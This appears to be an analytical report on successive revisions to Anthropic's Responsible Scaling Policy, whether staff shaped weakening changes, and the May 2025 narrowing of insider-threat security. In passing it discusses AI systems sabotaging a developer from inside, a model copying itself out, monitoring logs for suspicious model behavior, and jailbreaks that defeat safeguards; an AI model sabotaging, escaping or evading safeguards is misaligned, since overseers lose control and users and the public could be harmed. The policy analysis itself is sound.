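# Whether Anthropic employees influenced weakening revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy

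## What the policy is and who can change it

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from those models, meaning harms as severe as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. By July 2026 it had published nine versions, several of which made weaker commitments than the version before or covered fewer threats. The public record only partly shows whether employees pushed for, opposed or delayed those changes.

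### What Anthropic promised

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's 2023 undertaking as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model reached a stated level of ability, Anthropic would hold back training or deployment until stated protections were in place. It set no limit on how large a model could be.

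The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold. In version 2.2, a model crosses one threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It crosses another, for AI research, once it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

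Anthropic groups the protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, with security meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 has a stricter Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse of released models, and a stricter Security Standard, which guards against theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.

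Version 2.2 required Anthropic to test a model in full once it was notably more capable than the last one tested that way. This meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the ASL-3 protections. If those were not ready, senior management could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measure was sufficient, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. These duties make up the pause commitment,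 although Anthropic added that the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed most of this in February 2026. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it could not commit to following alone. Capability thresholds remain, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of controls, and the ASLs survive as labels for protections already in use. The new version also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding safety goals, and the Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from Anthropic's models, due every three to six months.

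Anthropic still has a duty to delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise the choice is its own. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest known, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. The current policy allows such a pause, but employees can no longer point to a general rule that requires one.

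### How a revision comes about

The rule for changing the policy is nearly the same in versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose a change, and the board of directors approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic then publishes the new text and records the differences in a changelog. Since version 3.0, Anthropic may publish on the day a change takes effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to publish beforehand.

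Anthropic was working under this rule when it replaced version 2.2 with the 2026 rewrite. It was almost certainly also working under the rule in May 2025, when it produced version 2.2 by changing the policy on insider-threat security. Anthropic (2026) described that change on its page of policy updates as an amendment to a footnote, so the rule would already have been in version 2.1.

The RSO is a designated staff member who proposes updates to the policy, oversees its implementation, approves decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts and, by default, receives reports from colleagues that the company may have broken the policy. The officer also makes judgment calls on what the policy means. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to following the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive wherever the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and to trying to clarify it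 in the next update. The policy's practical meaning can therefore change somewhat without a revision or the board's involvement.

The board approves changes to the policy, so its membership matters. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust (LTBT) as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake. The trust has a right to be consulted on policy changes but cannot veto them. It has more power over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Trustees who disliked a revision could in principle replace the directors who approved it. Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust a right to request outside review of Risk Reports and a say over who reviews them, but did not expand its role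 in policy changes beyond consultation.

The procedure does not require Anthropic to publish a draft, allow time for comment, disclose how directors voted or report what the trust advised, which makes a revision harder to reconstruct afterwards. Anthropic also foresaw that it might use the procedure to weaken the policy. In a footnote to the rule in version 2.2, it wrote that if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A revision that weakens the policy is therefore not in itself a breach of it.

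### Where staff come in

Ordinary employees have no vote on a revision, and the rule gives them no formal right to see a draft or comment on it.

In another footnote to version 2.2, however, Anthropic promised to establish "pathways" for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk from its models. The footnote did not require Anthropic to consult staff before changing the policy or to respond to what they said. It is missing from versions 3.0 and 3.4, but that is weak evidence about how the company works day to day, since employees can argue over a policy without a clause that lets them.

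Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to solicit comprehensive internal feedback on each Risk Report. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the RSO, and after approval to the board and the trust. The policy gives staff no comparable formal role in commenting on changes to the policy itself. Staff access to the reports has also narrowed a little. Version 3.0 entitled all staff with regular clearance to the final, unredacted reports, while version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy.

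Employees now also have some votes as stockholders. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Under the structure in the S-1 filing, employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on "certain limited matters". A company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, employees now have some say, jointly with the founders, in who ultimately controls the company. These votes cannot have affected any revision up to version 3.4, because Anthropic planned to create the employees' stock only when the share sale was complete.

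### The versions so far

The dates below come from the changelog that Anthropic appended to version 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New capability thresholds; less prescriptive rules for testing and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
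| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders left outside the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite: end of the general pause commitment, start of Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the LTBT over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
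| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports |

Not every revision weakened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, added a check on the company. Revisions have also become more frequent, with the second version coming thirteen months after the first and five versions coming in less than five months of 2026.

For the larger versions and most of the small ones, Anthropic gives reasons in the changelog or in a separate announcement. It does not say who wanted the change, though it gives a partial indication for some minor updates. It credited version 3.1 to unnamed "readers" who had noticed two places where the new text could be clearer. It attributed the revised research threshold in version 3.4 to issues that had "come up in discussion", without saying who took part. These remarks show that people other than the two official proposers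 can prompt a change of wording, but it is unclear whether any of them worked at Anthropic.

### Three kinds of influence

An employee can try to influence a revision by stopping or altering it, delaying it, or proposing and drafting it, and these approaches leave very different evidence.

Suppose an employee persuades the RSO to drop a weakening clause from a draft. Anthropic publishes only the version that the board approved, and its changelog compares that version with the last published one, so the public record would not show that anyone had suggested the clause. Proof of the employee's success would have to come from a participant's account, a leaked draft, or a later version that reversed an earlier change and gave the reason. Failure is easier to see, because people who lose an argument sometimes write about it, or resign and explain why. Comparing the number of known successes and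 protests will therefore tend to underestimate what staff achieve in private, though the absence of a public record is not evidence that they achieved anything.

Delay is even harder to detect, because the policy sets no timetable for revisions that an outsider could measure against. The thirteen months before version 2.0 would look the same whether staff had resisted it or the drafters had been slow. Good evidence would be a dated account from someone involved, or a release date that the company announced and then missed. Even a short delay can matter a great deal when a deadline is close. Anthropic narrowed its insider-threat security requirement eight days before it activated the ASL-3 Security Standard for Claude Opus 4. If the change had taken two weeks longer, the company would have faced the wider standard on the day of release.

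Drafting should be the easiest kind of influence to trace, since people who write a policy often explain it later. Under the current rule, employees literally take part in every revision, because the RSO and the chief executive are both employees. The more interesting cases are people below those two posts. The published versions are credited to the company rather than to individuals, so evidence about these people has to come from signed essays, interviews and job descriptions. Such accounts are firsthand, but a drafter who defends a text in public has a reason to present the work well. An employee who cares about safety may also conclude that an old commitment is unworkable and press the company to drop it.

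Staff can file a noncompliance report to formally allege that Anthropic has broken its policy. The report is about whether the company complied with the policy in force, not whether the policy should change. An employee who objects to a revision that weakens a rule can report conduct that broke the old rule while it still applied. Once the revision takes effect, the same conduct complies with the policy.

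## What the policy texts show was loosened

Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online and appends a changelog to the current one, so readers can work out what each revision newly allowed. The biggest change, the full rewrite in version 3.0, is the least documented. Its changelog entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is two sentences and a link, while the entry for version 2.0 runs to about a page. Anthropic also posts redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions has none for 3.0. Readers have to compare version 3.0 with its predecessor to find out what it removed.

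### Version 2.0: fewer fixed numbers

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented version 2.0 (October 2024) as based on a year's experience and practices from other high-consequence industries. The new text replaced several specific numbers and triggers with more general requirements. Four of the changes reduced what Anthropic had to do.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
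|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between full evaluations | Three months | Six months | The short interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Autonomous replication | A threshold that triggered stronger safeguards | A checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation | Abilities at that level would not call for ASL-3 |
| Margin of safety in testing | A fixed 6× buffer | Informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results | The science of evaluation could not support a precise figure |
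| ASL-2 Security Standard | Covered distillation attacks | Does not cover them | Models at ASL-2 had not reached harmful thresholds |

Version 2.0 dropped the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, and replaced it with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours. By then Anthropic would only "aim" to have the ASL-3 Security Standard in place, or nearly so. The buffer was a gap, measured in effective compute, between the models Anthropic tested and the threshold. In a distillation attack, someone trains a rival model on a stronger model's outputs.

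Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but they are also convenient because the revision relaxed two rules the company had broken. It had just missed the three-month interval by three days, and it had designed one set of tests without accounting for the buffer.

Other parts of version 2.0 increased Anthropic's obligations. They added the threshold for AI research and written reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, and included internal critics and outside experts in the assessments.

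The changelog leaves out what may have been the most important loosening, although Anthropic described the entry as a list of the most notable changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for the research organization GovAI, points out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover competitors reaching a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the wider exception was still in version 2.2. This made every safeguard in the policy conditional, in principle, on what competitors did, sixteen months before Anthropic rewrote the policy around that idea.

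Critics at the time worried more about who would decide. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the decision now lay with a chief executive who had every incentive to deploy, and that nobody would set the tests in advance. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified any evaluation either. This commenter understood that the chief executive and the RSO would only accept or reject a report arguing that a model was below a threshold. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the company did give up one check, the board's advance approval of tests. The company wrote in the changelog that its best tests changed too often for that.

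Anthropic did not name anyone who asked for or opposed these changes. It wrote that the three-month interval "forced teams" to put frequent testing ahead of better methods. The people who ran the evaluations may well have complained about the schedule, but the text doesn't confirm this.

### Version 2.1: the next level left undefined

In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to doing the same for each later level. The company would then know what protections the next level required, and which test results should cause concern, before it had a model that might need those protections.

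Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped this commitment. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so tying evaluations to levels would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a weaker duty, since a company can reconsider a list without changing it. The revision also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for helping state weapons programs.

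Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete. He argued that the company appeared to have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because it had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how ASLs worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy still lacked.

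He also asked what a commitment meant if the company could reverse it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and cited its procedure for amendments.

Lovely was right about the substance. In version 2.2, which was in force on the day of the release, Anthropic said it planned to add more information about the ASL-4 standards in a future update. It had settled little about ASL-4 security beyond the aim of protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers. The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the changelog, where Anthropic dates the decision to March 2025.

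The word "quietly" in Lovely's headline is only partly accurate. Anthropic recorded the dropped commitment in the policy's changelog, but its web page of updates mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds and omits the commitment it replaced. Neither identifies who made the decision.

### Version 3.0: commitments that depend on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic went much further and dropped the general pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces it with an appendix of duties that depend on what competitors do. The two duties that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

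When Anthropic is clearly alone in the lead with such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to keep up, but it does not have to delay development or deployment.

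But the policy does not require Anthropic to wait in the situation that worried it most, in which several companies are close together at the front of AI development and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

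The rewrite also moved stricter measures out of Anthropic's own obligations. Version 2.2 had required ASL-4 security at its higher thresholds. Version 3.0 recommends roughly equivalent protection for the whole industry, which it calls RAND SL4 (from a scale by the research institute RAND). In the column for its own plans, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections.

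Anthropic also dropped its requirement for an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 2.2 required one as soon as a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk as a precaution. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, at which the company recommends that the industry make a strong safety argument.

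In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite besides competition. First, its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become less interested in safety rules. Third, the higher protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND describes the level above SL4 as "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but had decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy.

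The last point is candid, and it makes the 2025 change look more important in hindsight. Anthropic was able to give up ASL-4 in 2026 without ever having written it. If it had defined ASL-4 before releasing Claude Opus 4, as it originally promised, it would have had to decide then whether it could meet the standard.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund wrote the most balanced outside assessment of version 3.0. GovAI published it as their own views. Their first reaction was negative but softened as they studied the text.

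The loss of the pause commitment worried Williams and Freund most. In their view, it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They expect less alarm over a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and justifies deployment anyway. They also wrote that Anthropic began from strong protections under the old policy and could lower them if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now begins from weaker protections and raises them only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

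Williams and Freund had several smaller complaints. They said Anthropic had let people believe its pause commitment was firmer than it was, given the exception for competitors, and that other companies might treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. They thought it could also have bound itself to measures that would burden it little, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain level. Instead, they said, it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also noted that Anthropic had dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from its list of risks without explaining why.

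They also credited the rewrite with improvements. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it has decided to go ahead, and it covers some models it uses only internally, which no other developer did in a structured way. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by pointing to the risks that competitors already create, the board and the LTBT must approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap has concrete near-term goals where the old policy had undefined standards. Anthropic also did not lower any protections already in place.

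Williams and Freund reached their overall verdict by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and invoked the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the added risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

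That argument depends on the premise that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund said they already thought a pause unlikely. Nine months later the company held back the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, though no rule required it to. Pausing releases is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing training, so the episode does not refute Williams and Freund, but it weakens the claim that the old promise was entirely unrealistic.

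Neither the new policy nor the announcement names an employee who wanted or opposed the rewrite. Williams and Freund say Holden Karnofsky, who has published his own account, led its development.

### The revisions since

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, groups the changes since the previous report under five headings: the threshold for automated research, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review.

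Anthropic attributed version 3.1 to readers' comments. Version 3.0 had set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic chose the pace of progress. That threshold is harder for a model to meet, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. AI can therefore speed up the company's research further before the threshold applies. Anthropic described the update as minor on its web page but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this definition in the changelog.

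Another change affects employees directly, and Anthropic did not list it on the web page. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic had dropped the word "separate" and was required only to solicit internal feedback. The change probably dates from version 3.1, whose changelog entry mentions the use of internal feedback. The new wording may involve more staff, but it does not guarantee that the reviewers are different people from the drafters.

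Version 3.2 tightened the policy. Anthropic now needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval when it chooses outside reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and is entitled to regular briefings. Anthropic gave no reason for the change and credited nobody, though the trustees may have asked for these powers.

Version 3.3 is harder to classify because its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons requires less damage but more expertise from the model. The old threshold applied to models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one applies to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise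 have to recruit. Anthropic explained only that the new wording better describes the threat it has in mind.

In version 3.4 Anthropic narrowed the research threshold. It decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down so much that overall progress stays steady or falls, because the threshold is meant to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors at an ever faster pace. Anthropic admitted that this idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". The current wording is broader in one respect, since it also covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects, whereas the threshold in version 3.0 depended on what a particular model could do.

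The other changes in version 3.4 also loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic limited which staff are guaranteed to see unredacted Risk Reports. It also allowed the reports to describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that it would not have to rush to include late developments. But it committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms.

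### A threshold met in November 2026

Within months Anthropic had to apply the definition it had been adjusting. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, tracked Anthropic's disclosures across successive drafts of the prospectus for its share sale. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

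The day before, the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, gives Anthropic's view that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released the same underlying model to all users under the name Fable, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

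Outsiders had already suspected that the company was close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had said publicly only that the factor was less than 2.

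Version 2.2 had a close equivalent of this threshold, called AI R&D-5, but crossing it had very different consequences. A model crossed the threshold if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had already interpreted this as two years of progress in one year.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least ASL-4, against theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious research projects on security; protection from state-level attackers is a recommendation to the industry |
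| Safety argument | Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case | A strong argument is a recommendation; Risk Reports must describe progress and findings |
| If protections are not ready | Adequate interim measures, or else restrict the model and pause training of comparable ones | No general duty to delay |
| Outside scrutiny | Input from outside experts | Review of Risk Reports by at least one independent party |

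Version 3.4 does ask for some demanding work at this threshold. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans systematic tests of alignment, or whether its models' goals and conduct match what the company intends. It had finished part of the program before November. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed a goal to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds. That goal covered only the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

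The stricter measures are in the column for the industry. They include protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. These employees pose a greater threat than the insiders whom the May 2025 change had excluded from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic would have to delay only in the circumstances set out in the appendix on competitors.

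Version 2.2 might not have stopped anything in November either. Its thresholds applied to models, and Anthropic did not believe that Mythos 5.2 had crossed this one. But version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would have struggled to meet it with an assessment it called uncertain. Before training or deploying a model that did reach the threshold, the company would have had to define ASL-4 security and then achieve it. It could also have invoked the exception for competitors, but only openly. The old rule would therefore probably have led to a delay or an explicit waiver. Under the new rule, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

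Zinner defends one aspect of the decision, arguing that a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act too late, because the research behind a new model is over by the time anyone can measure the results. Acting earlier means relying on forecasts, which outsiders cannot check unless they see them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was less forgiving and headed his discussion of this part of the system card with an accusation of gaslighting.

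### Timing and authorship

Several revisions came shortly before or after the rule they changed began to matter. Anthropic dropped the duty to define ASL-4 less than eight weeks before it released an ASL-3 model. It removed the threshold for entry-level research two weeks after writing that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. It narrowed the definition of accelerated research on 8 July 2026, one week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have met it.

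The dates fit two explanations. Anthropic may relax its rules when they are about to become burdensome, as a suspicious reader would conclude. It may also have found faults in the rules when it first had to apply them, as people often do, and it wrote openly in February 2026 that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. The published wording could have been the same even if some employees held one view and some the other.

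Anthropic credits outsiders more clearly than employees in the policy texts. In version 2.2 it thanked "many external groups" for their guidance, but mentioned "internal discussions" only as one of several influences on which dangerous capabilities it chose to track. The closest thing to a recorded disagreement among staff comes from METR. According to Zinner, METR wrote that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. A few at Anthropic may have leaned the other way, but they would have been disagreeing about a measurement, not about what the policy should require.

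## The May 2025 change to insider-threat security

In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring protection against model-weight theft by certain employees under its ASL-3 Security Standard. It made the change in a footnote, eight days before it released the first model under the standard. Later public comments by an employee who worked on the policy suggest that the change's meaning was unclear even inside the company.

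### From preparation to launch

Anthropic had been working toward the standard since at least October 2024, when it published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned to build. Several would have constrained its own staff. Nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and receive only the permissions the job required, for a limited time. Outside testers would simulate attacks by insiders, and fake copies of the weights would serve as bait.

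Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the standard into practice before any model needed it. Its most recent model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it thought one of its next releases might cross a threshold.

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic used these protections because it no longer had a strong enough argument that the model posed little risk of helping novices make biological or similar weapons.

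On 23 May, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic pointed out the change on LessWrong and accused the company of lowering its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

### Whom the standard covered

In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic described ASL-3 security largely as a set of measures. The company would strengthen its insider-threat program with controls that required more than one person, and would give staff incentives to report risks. A dedicated security team with access to designs and code would test for insider threats.

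Version 2.0 replaced those measures with an outcome: Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. It also listed which attackers counted. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis on LessWrong, noted that the 2024 text dealt only with security, while the 2023 text had dealt with "containment", which includes preventing a model from copying itself out of the company, although it hardly applied the idea at ASL-3.

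Version 2.1 did not change this part of the policy. A later amendment changed the footnote to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers that the standard covers. According to Anthropic, the only insiders explicitly excluded before the change were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic defines sophisticated insider risk as risk from an insider who has "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Any other employee poses only "basic insider risk", and the company still promised robust controls against that.

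| Would-be thief | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criminal group | Covered | Covered |
| Employee without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Covered, unless a highly sophisticated insider compromised by a state | Not covered |
| Employee working for a state | Footnote excludes only the highly sophisticated | Not covered |

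The last row probably changed less than it appears to have. The main text of version 2.2 separately excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, including those that work by compromising insiders. Since Anthropic says it amended only a footnote, that exclusion was presumably there already, and it would have covered most employees working for a foreign government. The main effect of the amendment was that, from 14 May, Anthropic no longer had to defend against an employee with access who steals the weights for money or out of a grievance.

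The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends entirely on access. An employee with no particular skill at theft is a sophisticated insider if they can request an hour on one of the relevant systems, while a brilliant security engineer who cannot get onto them is a basic one. The policy also does not say which systems "process" weights. Every server that runs Claude does so in some sense, and on that reading a large share of the technical staff might qualify. If Anthropic meant only systems where someone can read or copy the weight files, the group could be quite small.

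The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promised to maintain or improve in version 3.0 were therefore ones it had certified against the narrower standard.

### The argument in the changelog

Anthropic argued in one paragraph at the end of the policy that the dangers for which it required ASL-3 security did not justify protection against either excluded group. The weapons threat involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions) than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they do not change the risk much. The threat at the AI research threshold comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, so it generally does not depend on theft.

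Anthropic is probably right that someone who wants instructions for a weapon is more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal its weights. One Anthropic critic estimated on LessWrong in February 2026 that anyone could get past any model's safeguards with about ten hours of effort. If so, stealing the weights looks like a lot of trouble for little gain. But the critic added that nobody had published an easy way to make a *universal* jailbreak, the kind Anthropic's argument is about.

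However, the comparison leaves out how long the two problems last. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard required it to be able to do so promptly. It cannot recall weights that a thief has posted online, so a single theft could supply as many users as any jailbreak. The researcher who first criticized the change similarly argued that somebody might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people with worse intentions.

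The argument that jailbreaks make theft by employees unimportant should also apply to theft by criminal gangs, but Anthropic kept gangs in scope. It said it required the standard at the lower weapons threshold to protect against misuse and "model-weight theft by non-state adversaries", a category that includes disgruntled employees.

Much therefore depends on the claim that few employees could carry out a theft. Anthropic gave no figure. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reported that people he asked had taken the exclusion to cover about 50 to 100 people. He thought that a broader reading, which an Anthropic employee had proposed to him, would cover 2,000 to 3,000, some of them at the cloud companies that host Claude. The size of the group matters because a theft needs only one person. If one person in 10,000 attempted a theft in a given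 year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 1% in a group of 100 and about 22% in a group of 2,500.

The same employee, Holden Karnofsky, offered a better argument than the changelog's. He wrote that protection against people with authorized access is hard to achieve, and that promising it adds only limited security because a company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and vet its members. This is plausible, but a company also has selfish reasons to keep out hackers, and Anthropic still thought a promise about them was worth making.

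Treating insiders and outsiders separately also causes a practical problem, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. The text of version 2.2 still required Anthropic to stop these groups, since it covers criminal groups and its footnote excludes compromised insiders only when a state has compromised them. The outside researcher doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against such groups if an employee with the same access could steal the weights. Some defenses do work against only one of the two threats. Hardware security keys, for example, stop many account thieves but not dishonest employees. Limits on how much data can leave the network work against both.

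### The AI research threshold

The changelog's argument is weakest on AI research. Version 2.2 required the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that crossed the entry-level research threshold. That standard exists to prevent theft, so requiring it would be strange if theft were not part of the danger.

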